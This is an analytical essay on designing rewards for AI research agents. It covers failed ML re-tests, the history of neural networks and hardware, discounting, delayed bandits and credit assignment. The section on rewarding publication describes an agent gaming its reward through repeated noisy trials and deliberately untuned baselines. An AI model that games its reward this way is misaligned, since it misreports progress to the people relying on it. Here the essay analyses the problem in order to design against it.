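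By October 2026 the remaining argument was about what the training adds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the gains as substantial but says researchers still disagree about whether the training teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones. In one experiment, the original model wrote the answers, and a version trained with reinforcement learning replaced a few of its tokens. With these changes, the original model was more likely than the trained one to get at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from a few decisions, and that the training also narrows the range of solutions a model tries. The claim that reinforcement learning raises scores has held up better than some claims about how much it raises them and why.

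### Can anyone state an overall failure rate?

It is tempting to add up the re-tests:

| Re-test | Methods counted | Number that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, first study | 7 neural recommenders | 1 |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, extended study | 12 neural recommenders | 1 |
| Lucic and colleagues | 5 GAN losses from after 2014 | 0 |
| Narang and colleagues | about 50 Transformer variants | 5 to 15 |
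| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 8 models trained with reinforcement learning | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 Transformer modifications | 1 to 6 |

These numbers can't give a failure rate for machine learning, though they suggest that most new methods fail. Researchers usually re-test a subject because they already suspect something is wrong with it. Suppose 20% of all results are fragile, and re-testers are five times as likely to choose a fragile result as a sound one. Then about 56% of the results they re-test will be fragile, nearly three times the true rate. Zhao and colleagues say they chose their modifications to cover certain categories, not at random. A re-test that confirms what everybody believed is also less likely to be written up or attract attention.

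The ranges in the table come from different definitions of success. Zhao and colleagues found six improvements at the usual 5% threshold, two after correcting for the number of tests, and one after also requiring the improvement to hold in the larger model. The failure rate in that experiment is therefore 68%, 89% or 95%. For the 2021 re-test, they count about five meaningful improvements, but about 15 variants finished their initial training with a lower error than the baseline. Muon is hard to classify because it was faster than AdamW, but less than twice as fast.

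A broader study was more encouraging, but it tested only whether results could be reproduced. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code, and reported in 2019 that 63.5% of the attempts had succeeded. Raff had picked the papers out of interest over several years, so this wasn't a random sample either. Many of the methods in the table would count as successes on this measure, because their results could be reproduced and the problem was a weak comparison.

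Very few of the re-tested methods were as celebrated as capsule networks. Most came from ordinary papers at good conferences. Famous results may be more reliable, because more people try to use them, or less reliable, because surprising results attract the most praise. To measure how often results fail to hold up, somebody would have to draw papers at random from a past conference, decide in advance what counts as success, and tune the old and new methods equally hard. Doing the same with a sample of prize-winning papers would show whether celebrated results fail at a different rate.

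### What a reward at publication would have paid for

Leading conferences accepted many of these results, so a reward for publication would have rewarded them. It would also have rewarded residual networks and Adam, so it would have had some value. But a research agent trained on it could learn to produce work that only looks like progress.

Suppose that an agent earns a reward whenever its new method beats the old one by at least 5 points on AIME 2024, and that scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the new method is no better and the agent runs each method once, it will earn the reward about 24% of the time. An agent that tries five such methods, with a fresh run of the old method each time, has a 75% chance of being rewarded at least once. Averaging ten runs of each method would cut the chance of a false reward for a single method from 24% to about 1%.

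Repeating an experiment doesn't correct for a badly tuned old method, because every run favours the new one. An agent rewarded for the size of its improvement over the old method has no reason to look for better settings for that method, and training would reinforce any habit of neglecting them. Either someone else has to do that tuning, or the agent has to be rewarded for doing it well.

Exaggerated gains can be detected much sooner than neglected ideas. Wen and colleagues needed a lot of computing power, but many of the optimisers they tested were only a year or two old. Giving the reward after an independent re-test could therefore remove many false successes with only a modest delay. It would also sometimes penalise good ideas, such as an optimiser whose settings the re-testers had scaled wrongly or a method whose benefit appears only in larger models.

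Waiting longer doesn't always make the reward more accurate. If the reward were based on which methods people still use, layer-by-layer pretraining would have received a large reward in 2009 and almost none in 2013, although nobody had found anything wrong with it.

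## Did recognition wait for evidence, for computing power or for people to change their minds?

Three common explanations for the long neglect of neural networks are that researchers lacked some piece of knowledge, that they lacked the computers and data, and that they had the evidence and ignored it. Each leads us to expect something different in the historical record.

If knowledge was missing, nobody could have recognised the idea's value until someone invented a necessary part or worked out a theory for judging it. In 1972 the biologist Gunther Stent called such discoveries "premature", meaning that no short chain of reasoning connected them to accepted knowledge. Van Raan gives a possible example from physics, a 1994 theoretical paper on flat honeycomb sheets of silicon atoms. Hardly anyone cited it for almost 15 years, until researchers studying graphene, a similar sheet made of carbon,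 took an interest. If this explanation is right, capable people who try an idea early should fail, and recognition should come soon after someone supplies the missing knowledge.

If a lack of computing power delayed recognition, the idea was already complete, but its advantage appeared only with faster computers or more data. Small experiments should then give unimpressive results, and researchers should return to several neglected ideas at around the same time, once fast enough machines exist.

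The third explanation is prejudice, which here covers hostility, fashion, funding decisions and the neglect of outsiders. If prejudice caused the delay, persuasive evidence should already have existed or been easy to produce, and acceptance should depend on who presented the idea.

Either missing hardware or prejudice could explain why the revival came only in 2012, since a dramatic contest win can also change minds. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether an affordable experiment at the time would have shown the idea's value to someone who had no stake in the answer and compared it with the best alternative. If so, prejudice probably caused the delay. If the experiment would have cost too much, the obstacle was hardware, and if no amount of money would have helped, the obstacle was missing knowledge.

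### *Perceptrons* and the first collapse

The best-known story of prejudice is about the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *θ* and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt proved that a simple learning rule would find suitable weights for a task whenever they existed.

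For some easy tasks, no weights give the right outputs. Suppose a unit has two inputs and should output 1 when exactly one of them is on. It must output 0 when both are off, so *θ* can't be negative. Either input alone must make it output 1, so *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are both greater than *θ*. Their sum is then greater than 2*θ*, which is at least *θ*, so the unit outputs 1 when both inputs are on, when it should output 0. Researchers knew by 1961 that an intermediate layer of units solves the problem, but they had no effective rule for training one.

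In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about the limits of networks with one trainable layer. They offered only an intuition that extending the work to networks with more layers would prove sterile. According to the popular account, the book halted neural network research for over a decade.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the participants and found a different order of events. Two of the three main American groups had given up on neural networks before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared, after years of failing to train intermediate layers. One had moved to adaptive filters and antennas and the other to robotics. Rosenblatt, who led the third, had listed the training problem among fifteen unsolved problems in 1962 and kept working on perceptrons until his death in 1971. Olazaran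 calls the book the "final push", though Minsky had been making many of its arguments since the late 1950s. Minsky claimed a larger effect for the book, saying in 1981 that it had stopped a literature of several thousand papers.

The researchers who left neural networks had a good technical reason, because their machines had stopped improving. Olazaran argues that the field gave up on these networks for social reasons, and is right that nothing in the proofs justified abandoning networks with several trainable layers. But Olazaran assumes from the outset that technical superiority results from how a scientific controversy ends and can't cause that ending. Anyone who starts from that assumption will find a social explanation, whatever the evidence.

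Money also mattered. Olazaran's interviewees recalled that the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main backer, could give grants of $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's agency ARPA (later DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never got ARPA's money, and had trouble raising more well before 1969. Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* includes a fairy tale in which two sister sciences fall out over the money of "Lord DARPA", and Papert and Minsky play the huntsman sent to kill one of them. Yet Marshall Yovits, who had overseen the Navy's support for Rosenblatt, told Olazaran that a larger machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

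A general shortage of funds probably doesn't explain the decline in neural network research. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh (2023) argues that the AI community grew steadily during the 1970s. According to the podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with him, the idea of a freeze came mainly from a few privileged laboratories that had lost easy government money. Neural network research shrank while the rest of the field grew, which is consistent with a deliberate choice against it. But American agencies were supporting Rumelhart and Hinton by the late 1970s or early 1980s, according to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*, so the choice wasn't absolute.

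An American quarrel can't be the whole explanation, because European researchers didn't establish a good way of training several layers either. Olazaran describes neural network research in Europe as relatively strong in the 1970s, and a 1973 British review gave brain-like computing as much attention as its main rival, symbolic AI. The comparison is rough, though, because many of the European researchers were more interested in the brain than in building useful machines.

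### Could backpropagation have proved itself in 1970?

Perceptron researchers lacked backpropagation. *Backstory of backpropagation* suggests several reasons why they missed it, including bad luck. They believed real neurons either fire or don't, so they built units that output only 0 or 1. A small change to a weight in such a unit usually leaves the output the same and occasionally flips it, so there is no slope for backpropagation to follow. Units with smooth outputs fix this, and Rosenblatt had studied them. He even tried a "back-propagating" correction for the earlier layer, but based it on rules of thumb instead of calculus.

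The best argument that knowledge was missing is that able people worked on the problem for years without finding the answer. But control engineers already had a closely related method for steering rockets and other systems, so the missing part was small and available in a neighbouring field.

Minsky and Papert disagreed about whether hardware was the obstacle. Minsky told Olazaran that in 1970 computers were "perhaps too slow and expensive". Papert wrote in 1988 that researchers could easily have run the famous demonstrations of the 1980s in 1970. He meant this as a criticism, since the examples were so small that they proved little. His claim about computing requirements can be checked against one demonstration from 1986, in which a network with 17 adjustable weights learned to detect mirror symmetry in a row of six inputs. Training took 1,425 passes through 64 examples. At about six operations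 per weight per example, training required roughly 9 million operations, or about a minute and a half on a large computer of the early 1960s that did 100,000 a second.

That experiment would have shown a fair judge that intermediate layers could learn, but not that they were useful. A commenter in an online discussion of *the perceptron controversy* estimated that training TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon program of the early 1990s, took about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. At 10 million operations a second, close to the best speed available in 1970, this would have taken 23 days. Another commenter objected that backgammon wasn't a useful application and that small conventional programs did most practical jobs more cheaply.

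The best evidence that prejudice delayed recognition comes from Paul Werbos, who had backpropagation by about 1971. Werbos told Olazaran that Minsky dismissed it as unpromising and insisted that neurons were all-or-nothing. In 1972 Werbos wrote a clear 20-page account of how to train a multilayer perceptron. A Harvard scientist agreed that it would work but said it wasn't enough for a doctorate. Werbos then applied the method to forecasting nationalism instead. Around 1981, another proposal failed because, as Werbos remembers it, the reviewer said a civil servant was not the right person for the project.

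These are Werbos's own recollections, and he had an interest in establishing priority. But Minsky independently remembered the meeting, and explained that the method had seemed impractical because it was slow and likely to get stuck at a poor solution. The worry about getting stuck also had something to do with hardware. *Backstory of backpropagation* argues that with cheap computing and data, researchers would have discovered that the solutions where large networks get stuck are almost as good as the best one.

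Researchers could therefore have resolved the main technical doubt with a small experiment roughly 15 years before the 1986 paper did. Much of that delay looks like prejudice, or at least a lack of curiosity. The 26 years between that paper and the revival of 2012 are harder to explain this way, because by then researchers had run the small experiments and the open question was whether large networks would work.

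### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) attributes most of this later delay to machines. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Charles Babbage's analytical engine, an 1837 design for a general-purpose computer, is an early example of an idea that lost. Babbage had trouble making parts precise enough, and others had to rediscover the main ideas a century later.

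Neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, which a computer can do in parallel. Ordinary processors work largely in sequence and spend much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. Graphics chips were designed for drawing games and films but are also good at parallel multiplication, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores for a well-known 2012 experiment in recognising cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

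Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited symbolic AI, an approach based on logical rules. People working on neural networks mostly had to write their own tools in lower-level languages.

A shortage of computing power ends as computers get cheaper, but an idea that doesn't suit existing chips can keep falling behind, because chip designers optimise for whatever is already popular. By Hooker's figures, a new chip takes two or three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect diffusion models for text, even if those would be better in the long run.

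The theory's weakness is that supporters of any failed idea can say it needed different chips. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on other hardware.

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that 70 years of AI research show that general methods able to use ever more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997 a program using massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later took the trend further.

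Sutton attributes this repeated mistake to both hardware and psychology. Over the few years of a typical project, computing power is roughly fixed, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, computing gets much cheaper and the general method overtakes it, but by then researchers have become attached to their approach. Even a fair judge would have chosen the losing method if they had looked only at current scores.

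Sutton's lesson can't be used to predict which methods will become important, because many general methods can make use of more computing power and most never become important. Building in knowledge isn't always a mistake, either. Convolutional networks assume that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears in an image, and Sutton lists that assumption among the few still in use.

### Gains that grow with scale

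Researchers can measure how much an idea's advantage depends on scale, usually with the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs only a tenth of the computing power to match an old one, its gain is 10. An earlier estimate put the total gain in language model training between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where that gain came from by removing improvements from a small Transformer. Most changes had gains of less than 2, and all of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, had a gain of less than 10.

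They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. Suppose that the LSTM's avoidable error falls with computing power *C* as *C*<sup>−*α*</sup>, and the Transformer's falls faster, as *C*<sup>−*β*</sup>. Working out how much computing each needs to reach the same error gives

gain ∝ *C*<sup>1 − *α*/*β*</sup>

where *C* is the computing power the LSTM uses. If *α*/*β* were 0.7, the gain would double with every tenfold increase in *C*. An idea worth a factor of 2 in a student's experiment would be worth 128 in one a million times larger. An idea that halved efficiency in the student's experiment would be worth 32, although the student would have had every reason to drop it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of such ideas but don't identify one.

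In their experiments, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing power of a typical notable model in 2023, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain to a better way of dividing computing power between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain they could account for.

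The extrapolation is long, because the largest model they trained had only 29 million weights. They also warn that researchers know much less about tuning large LSTMs than about tuning large Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

The Transformer is a poor example of an idea hidden by a lack of hardware. An eightfold gain is easy to notice, even if some of it came from refinements added after 2017, and researchers adopted the Transformer quickly. A better example is how to divide computing power between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured larger models over more data, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow together. The two rules work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's group tested and diverge only in larger models. Even so, later researchers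 traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to uncounted weights and a badly chosen training setting, so a more careful small experiment might have caught it.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power was used for the original paper on each of 36 innovations later used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. About half of the innovations could have been developed with at most eight H100s, a standard AI chip, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A quarter needed almost no computing power, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

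These results support the view that many good ideas can be shown to have some value with little computing power. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the first paper, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. The list also can't include ideas that nobody yet had enough computing power to demonstrate. Moreover, some experiments that are easy to run now were once impossible. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on a single machine with eight graphics chips. A 1989 workstation, running about a million operations a second, would have needed more than a million years to do the same work.

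### Convolutional networks, LSTMs and diffusion models

The experiment needed to test convolutional networks on reading digits was small enough to run in 1989. Karpathy's *Deep Neural Nets* describes LeCun's network as having about 1,000 neurons and training on 7,291 small greyscale images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, according to Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*. The result would have convinced a fair judge that convolutional networks could read digits, and banks were relying on them by the late 1990s.

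Training on photographs required far more computation. AlexNet's training set held about 1.2 million colour images, or nearly 100,000 times as many pixel values as LeCun's. If training time grew in proportion, the Sun workstation would have needed about 800 years to train even a network as small as LeCun's, and AlexNet was thousands of times larger. A convincing test on photographs became practical only around 2010, once researchers had graphics chips and the ImageNet collection, so prejudice can explain only two or three years of neglect.

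The best argument that prejudice delayed recognition is that researchers could have run a smaller test earlier. A test on 60,000 tiny colour photographs would have taken the Sun computer about 300 days, but a machine 50 times as fast was available by around 2000 and could have finished in less than a week. Nobody had labelled such a collection, perhaps because few people thought it worthwhile. Fei-Fei Li, who led the work on ImageNet, has said that colleagues advised against the project.

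But it is unclear whether a convolutional network would have won that test, because researchers didn't yet know how to train one well. In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network and added modern training techniques. *深度神经网络*, Siji Weekly's summary of his work, reports that these techniques cut the error rate by 60%. Hardware was probably the main cause of the delay and missing knowledge the second, though researchers needed better hardware to discover some of the techniques.

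For LSTMs, the answer depends on what evidence people wanted. The artificial tasks of 1997 needed little computing power and showed that the memory worked. Speech and handwriting needed methods that had not yet been invented. The forget gate came a few years later, and it was 2006 before Alex Graves and colleagues published a way to train the network on a recording and its transcript without marking where each sound begins and ends. The LSTMs that won the handwriting contests of 2009 used this method, as did Google's speech system in 2015. More computing power alone would not have made that demonstration possible in 1997.

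The case that prejudice delayed the adoption of LSTMs is stronger for the years after 2006. A small group in Switzerland and Germany did most of the development, while the large speech laboratories had spent decades refining a rival method. The evidence that hardware also caused delay is that LSTMs clearly outperformed other methods in speech recognition only with graphics chips and far more recordings. Missing knowledge explains roughly the first ten of the 18 to 21 years before LSTMs were widely adopted. Hardware and prejudice explain the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

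Diffusion models come closest to a case where only knowledge was missing. The 2015 paper had the central idea, but its pictures were worse than those from the best rival methods. The 2020 version used a better network and a simpler training goal, predicting the noise in a picture. Training it on small pictures took about 11 hours on hardware comparable to eight high-end graphics chips. A good laboratory could probably have done a similar run in 2015, over a few weeks, if it had known the method.

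Prejudice may have delayed recognition, because fashion kept people from looking for the recipe. GANs were producing sharp pictures by then, and most researchers interested in generating images worked on improving them. If a few more people had worked on diffusion, they might have found the simplification by 2017. Computing power mattered more for the popular image generators of 2022, which were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures.

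### What the causes mean for a reward

Prejudice that delays recognition need not affect a reward based on measured performance. If a research agent in 1972 had earned its reward by getting a network to detect mirror symmetry, the opinions of Minsky or a Harvard committee wouldn't have mattered. Prejudice could still affect the choice of test, because AI researchers of the time might well have chosen logic puzzles on which neural networks did badly. A reward based on citations or reviews would reflect the prejudice directly.

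A delay caused by hardware is shorter for anyone with a large cluster. If an idea needs *K* times the computing power a laboratory has, and that power grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait is

years = ln *K* / ln *g*

Barnett cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. At that rate, a laboratory with a fixed budget would wait 26 years for a thousandfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure showing that the computing used for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, which would bring a thousandfold increase in about five years.

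The problem returns at each new scale, however. Nobody can test every idea at the size of the largest model they plan to build, so an agent's experiments will always be smaller than the final system. Kaplan's group had far more computing power than a university and still published a rule that failed in larger models. An agent with a thousand times as much could have settled that question quickly, but it still couldn't detect an advantage that appears only in models larger than any it has tested.

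More computing power does little to supply missing knowledge. In 2015, a reward based on measured performance would have favoured GANs over diffusion models, and that would have been correct on the evidence available. Research agents might shorten these delays by finding the missing parts sooner, especially where another field already has them, as control engineers had the mathematics behind backpropagation. But an agent that proposed an incomplete idea would still receive no reward for it until someone completed it.

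## What does a long delay do to a learning signal?

Some research outcomes would take years to arrive even with unlimited computing power, because they depend on what other people build on an idea. The delay alone does little harm to learning. Most of the harm comes from problems that tend to accompany a long delay: successes are rare, many later contributions share the credit, and the field changes before the outcome arrives.

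Pignatelli and colleagues note that researchers often confuse late rewards with rare ones. An action can have frequent effects that all arrive late, or rare effects that arrive immediately. There are also two kinds of delay. In the first, little that happens during the wait matters, as when a finished experiment sits in a queue for analysis. In the second, success requires further steps, as when a player picks up a key and must later find the door it opens. The LSTM is a research example of the second kind, because its success in speech and handwriting needed the forget gate and a new training method.

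### Discounting

The return is the total reward that follows a choice. Most reinforcement learning methods give later rewards less weight, multiplying by a discount factor *γ* for every step of waiting:

return = *r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

If each step is a month, a reward that arrives after ten years is multiplied by *γ*<sup>120</sup>, where *γ* is the discount factor. The reward keeps about 30% of its value if *γ* is 0.99, and about 0.2% if *γ* is 0.95.

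Suppose an agent can pursue a minor result worth 1 in six months or a major one worth 100 in ten years. With a discount factor of 0.99 per month, the minor result is worth 0.94 today and the major one is worth 30. With a factor of 0.95, they are worth 0.74 and 0.21, so the agent would learn to prefer the minor result.

A designer can set the discount factor to 1 so that delayed rewards count in full. Setting it lower gives distant consequences less weight, which makes learning less noisy. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that this works well when the effects of actions fade quickly, as in many Atari games, but gives biased estimates when the effects last. That bias matters for a research agent deciding whether to pursue an idea whose value may take a decade to become clear, because the effects of that choice are among the longest-lasting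 of any it makes.

Training can favour quick results even without discounting. Suppose many copies of an agent run experiments in parallel, and training updates the agent whenever an experiment finishes. A one-hour experiment can finish ten times while a ten-hour experiment finishes once, so the shorter experiment supplies ten times as many updates. To correct for this, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) weights each update by how long the action took.

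*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) instead subtracts the agent's average hourly reward from an action's reward for each hour the action takes. An agent that averages 0.1 per hour would need a reward above 1 from a ten-hour experiment to exceed its average. The subtraction makes sense for an experiment that keeps the agent waiting, but not for a ten-year wait during which the agent can work on other things.

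### Delay in a stable world

Theorists study the effect of delay using bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options without knowing their average payoffs. The agent's regret is how much less it earned than it would have by always choosing the best option. In a stable problem, each option's payoffs come from a probability distribution that never changes.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that in stable problems

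regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ<sub>i</sub> Δ<sub>i</sub>*G*<sub>i</sub>

Here Δ<sub>i</sub> is how much worse option *i* is on average than the best one, and *G*<sub>i</sub> is the largest number of results from option *i* that the agent is ever waiting for at once. If delays have a limit, the extra term stops growing, however long the agent continues.

The proof uses an ordinary learning algorithm designed for immediate feedback. An outer program stores results in a separate queue for each option as they arrive. When the inner algorithm picks an option, the outer program gives it a result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the outer program keeps choosing that option until a result arrives. An option's results all come from the same distribution, so it doesn't matter which one the inner algorithm gets, and it learns as though there were no delay.

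Suppose a laboratory starts one project a week and can choose between two kinds, which succeed 50% and 40% of the time. Results take ten years, or 520 weeks. If the laboratory splits its projects evenly while it waits, it gets about 26 fewer successes than if it had always chosen the better kind. After that, a result arrives every week and it can learn normally. Always choosing the better kind would produce about 2,600 successes over a century, so the loss from the delay is about 1%.

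Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues tightened the bound in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025). In their version, the loss from delay depends on the average gap between the options and the best one, as it does when the laboratory splits its projects evenly. Apart from logarithmic factors, this matches a known lower limit, so no method could avoid most of the loss.

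The bound is less reassuring for a laboratory that needs good judgment within five years, because it would get no feedback in that time. Working faster would not help either. A laboratory that starts 1,000 projects a week would lose about 26,000 successes before the first results arrived, the same share of its output as at a slower pace.

### A field that changes during the wait

The harm from delay stays bounded only if old results remain informative about new choices. Theorists also study the opposite extreme, in which payoffs can change arbitrarily from one round to the next. For a fixed delay of *d* rounds, Joulani and colleagues use *d* + 1 copies of an ordinary algorithm. The copies take turns, so each sees the result of its last choice before it chooses again, but each learns from only a small fraction of the choices. If the ordinary algorithm's regret would grow with the square root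 of the number of rounds, the delay raises the upper bound on regret by a factor of √(*d* + 1), which is about 23 for a delay of 520 weekly rounds.

Even this guarantee only compares the agent with the best single option over the whole period. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) uses a harder standard, the best option at each moment. If the time between abrupt changes in the environment is about as long as the delay, every result is out of date when it arrives and the agent can't learn anything.

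A long delay can make a learning signal misleading when a field changes. An agent trained in 2010 on the outcomes of 1990s machine learning ideas could reasonably have learned that neural networks were a bad bet, two years before AlexNet. But some lessons hold for much longer. If Sutton is right that general methods have benefited from cheaper computing for 70 years, an agent could have learned that lesson from very late results and it would still have been useful.

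Vernade and colleagues show that an agent can keep up with change if it sees an early signal whose connection to the late outcome stays fixed. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) adds that the early signal doesn't help if that connection can change arbitrarily.

### Many contributions to one outcome

Suppose an early choice adds 1 point to a project's final value, and each of *T* later choices adds or subtracts 1 point at random. We can estimate the effect of the early choice by comparing *n* projects that made it with *n* that did not. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2*T*/*n*), so *n* has to be 8*T* for the 1-point effect to be twice the standard error. With 10 later choices we need 80 projects of each kind, and with 1,000 we need 8,000.

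Some training methods give every action in a long task the same final reward. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* shows that with such methods, when individual actions have little influence on the result, the variance of the training signal grows almost in proportion to the number of steps.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, applies this to agents that work over many turns. A turn is one response from the model followed by the result of its action. In a task with 100 turns and a single pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a task with one turn. This is a rule of thumb based on variance, and in standard deviations the noise is only 10 times as large. The problem also appears in experiments the survey describes, where agents rewarded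 only for the final result fell into repeating themselves.

Zhang mentions a coding setup in which a task took about 64 turns on average. The later history of a successful research idea involves far more choices, and people outside the agent's control make most of them.

More data will eventually average out random noise, but Zhang proves that in some cases we can't tell from any amount of data whether a choice helped or hurt. Suppose strong research groups always use method A, weak groups always use method B, there are equally many of each, and every project succeeds. Perhaps the strong groups would have failed with B, while the weak groups would have succeeded with either method, which makes A better on average. Or perhaps the weak groups would have failed with A, while the strong groups would have succeeded with either, which makes B better on average. The record is the same in both cases,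 so to tell them apart we would need to know which groups were strong and see some of them use the other method.

The direct solution is to return to the moment of the choice, try something else and compare the outcomes. Designers can do this for a coding agent if they save the complete state of its environment, but nobody can rerun machine learning research from 1997 without the LSTM paper to see what would have happened.

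### Passing credit backwards

Temporal-difference learning reduces the noise by estimating how much reward will follow from each stage of a task. Like Samuel's checkers program, it corrects each estimate using a later one:

change in estimate = step size × (reward + *γ* × next stage's estimate − this stage's estimate)

Suppose every project goes from an idea to a small experiment, then to a large experiment, and finally to adoption, which brings a reward of 1. The estimated value of each stage starts at 0, the step size is 0.1 and there is no discounting. After ten projects that all end in adoption, the estimate is 0.65 for the large experiment, 0.26 for the small one and 0.07 for the idea. The true value of all three is 1, but each update carries information about the reward back only one stage.

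Once the estimate for large experiments is accurate, the agent can credit an idea for reaching a large experiment without waiting for adoption. The estimate is also less noisy than a single final outcome because it averages over what happened after many earlier experiments.

The method has trouble with long chains. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that the number of updates needed to correct the early estimates can grow exponentially with the number of steps, although in the simple example above it grows only in proportion. Errors can also build up, because the method updates each estimate using another that may be wrong. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that these errors accumulated in tasks with many steps, and that larger networks or different training settings helped little.

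Pignatelli and colleagues point out that such methods have another weakness. They tend to credit whatever happened shortly before the reward. If a player picks up a key, wanders for hundreds of moves and then reaches the goal, the last few moves get most of the credit at first. Applied to the history of convolutional networks, this kind of learning would credit the graphics chips of 2012 long before it credited the designs of the 1980s.

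RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the final return at every point in a history, then rewards each step by how much it changed the prediction, so information doesn't have to pass back step by step. For example, suppose the predicted return is 0.2 after someone proposes an idea, still 0.2 after an inconclusive pilot study, and 0.7 after an engineering improvement. The project then succeeds and earns 1. The four steps receive 0.2, 0, 0.5 and 0.3. These add up to the original reward, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing it this way doesn't change which policy is best. If the predictions are poor, a final correction keeps the total the same, but misleading rewards along the way can still slow learning.

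In one test, an agent could walk away from a time bomb and collect small rewards immediately, or defuse it for a reward at the end that was better on average. RUDDER's advantage over standard methods grew with the delay, seemingly exponentially.

The results on 52 Atari games were much weaker. Adding RUDDER to a standard method raised final scores on 29 games and lowered them on 23. If RUDDER had no effect, a result at least this good would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The gains were considerable on four games that the researchers chose because their rewards were delayed.

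Other researchers have since tried simpler ways of dividing the return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share, much like the scheme Minsky criticised in 1961.

For research ideas, the main limitation of RUDDER is that it learns from completed histories. It can extract more from existing outcomes, but it can't make the first ones arrive sooner. Its predictions can also be accurate without identifying causes. In the example of the strong and weak groups, it would not be able to tell which method deserved the credit.

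### When few ideas matter

Suppose 1 research idea in 100 matters, and a judge correctly identifies 80% of the ideas that matter and 80% of those that don't. Of 10,000 ideas, 100 matter, and the judge approves 80 of those. The judge also wrongly approves 20% of the other 9,900, or 1,980 ideas. Only 80 of the 2,060 approved ideas, about 4%, matter.

That is still nearly four times better than picking at random. But for half of the approved ideas to be worthwhile, the judge would have to reject more than 99% of the bad ideas while still approving 80% of the good ones. These numbers would be the same even if the judge answered immediately.

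A judge this unreliable can still be useful for training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled a common way of training language models, in which the model produces several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. They found that the direction of learning depends on

*J* = share of good answers approved − share of bad answers approved

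The judge in the example has a *J* of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Good answers become more common when *J* is positive, and the judge's mistakes mainly slow training, but a negative *J* means that training makes the model worse. In experiments that deliberately corrupted the rewards for writing Python programs, the effect of training also reversed when *J* crossed zero.

In this model, rarity slows learning far more than the judge's mistakes do. If *g* is the share of good answers and *σ* is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, then

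speed of improvement ∝ (*J*/*σ*) × *g*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *g*)<sup>2</sup>

With the 80% judge, an agent whose ideas are good 1% of the time improves about 500 times more slowly than one whose ideas are good half the time. An agent that never produces a good idea doesn't improve at all, because there is nothing to reinforce.

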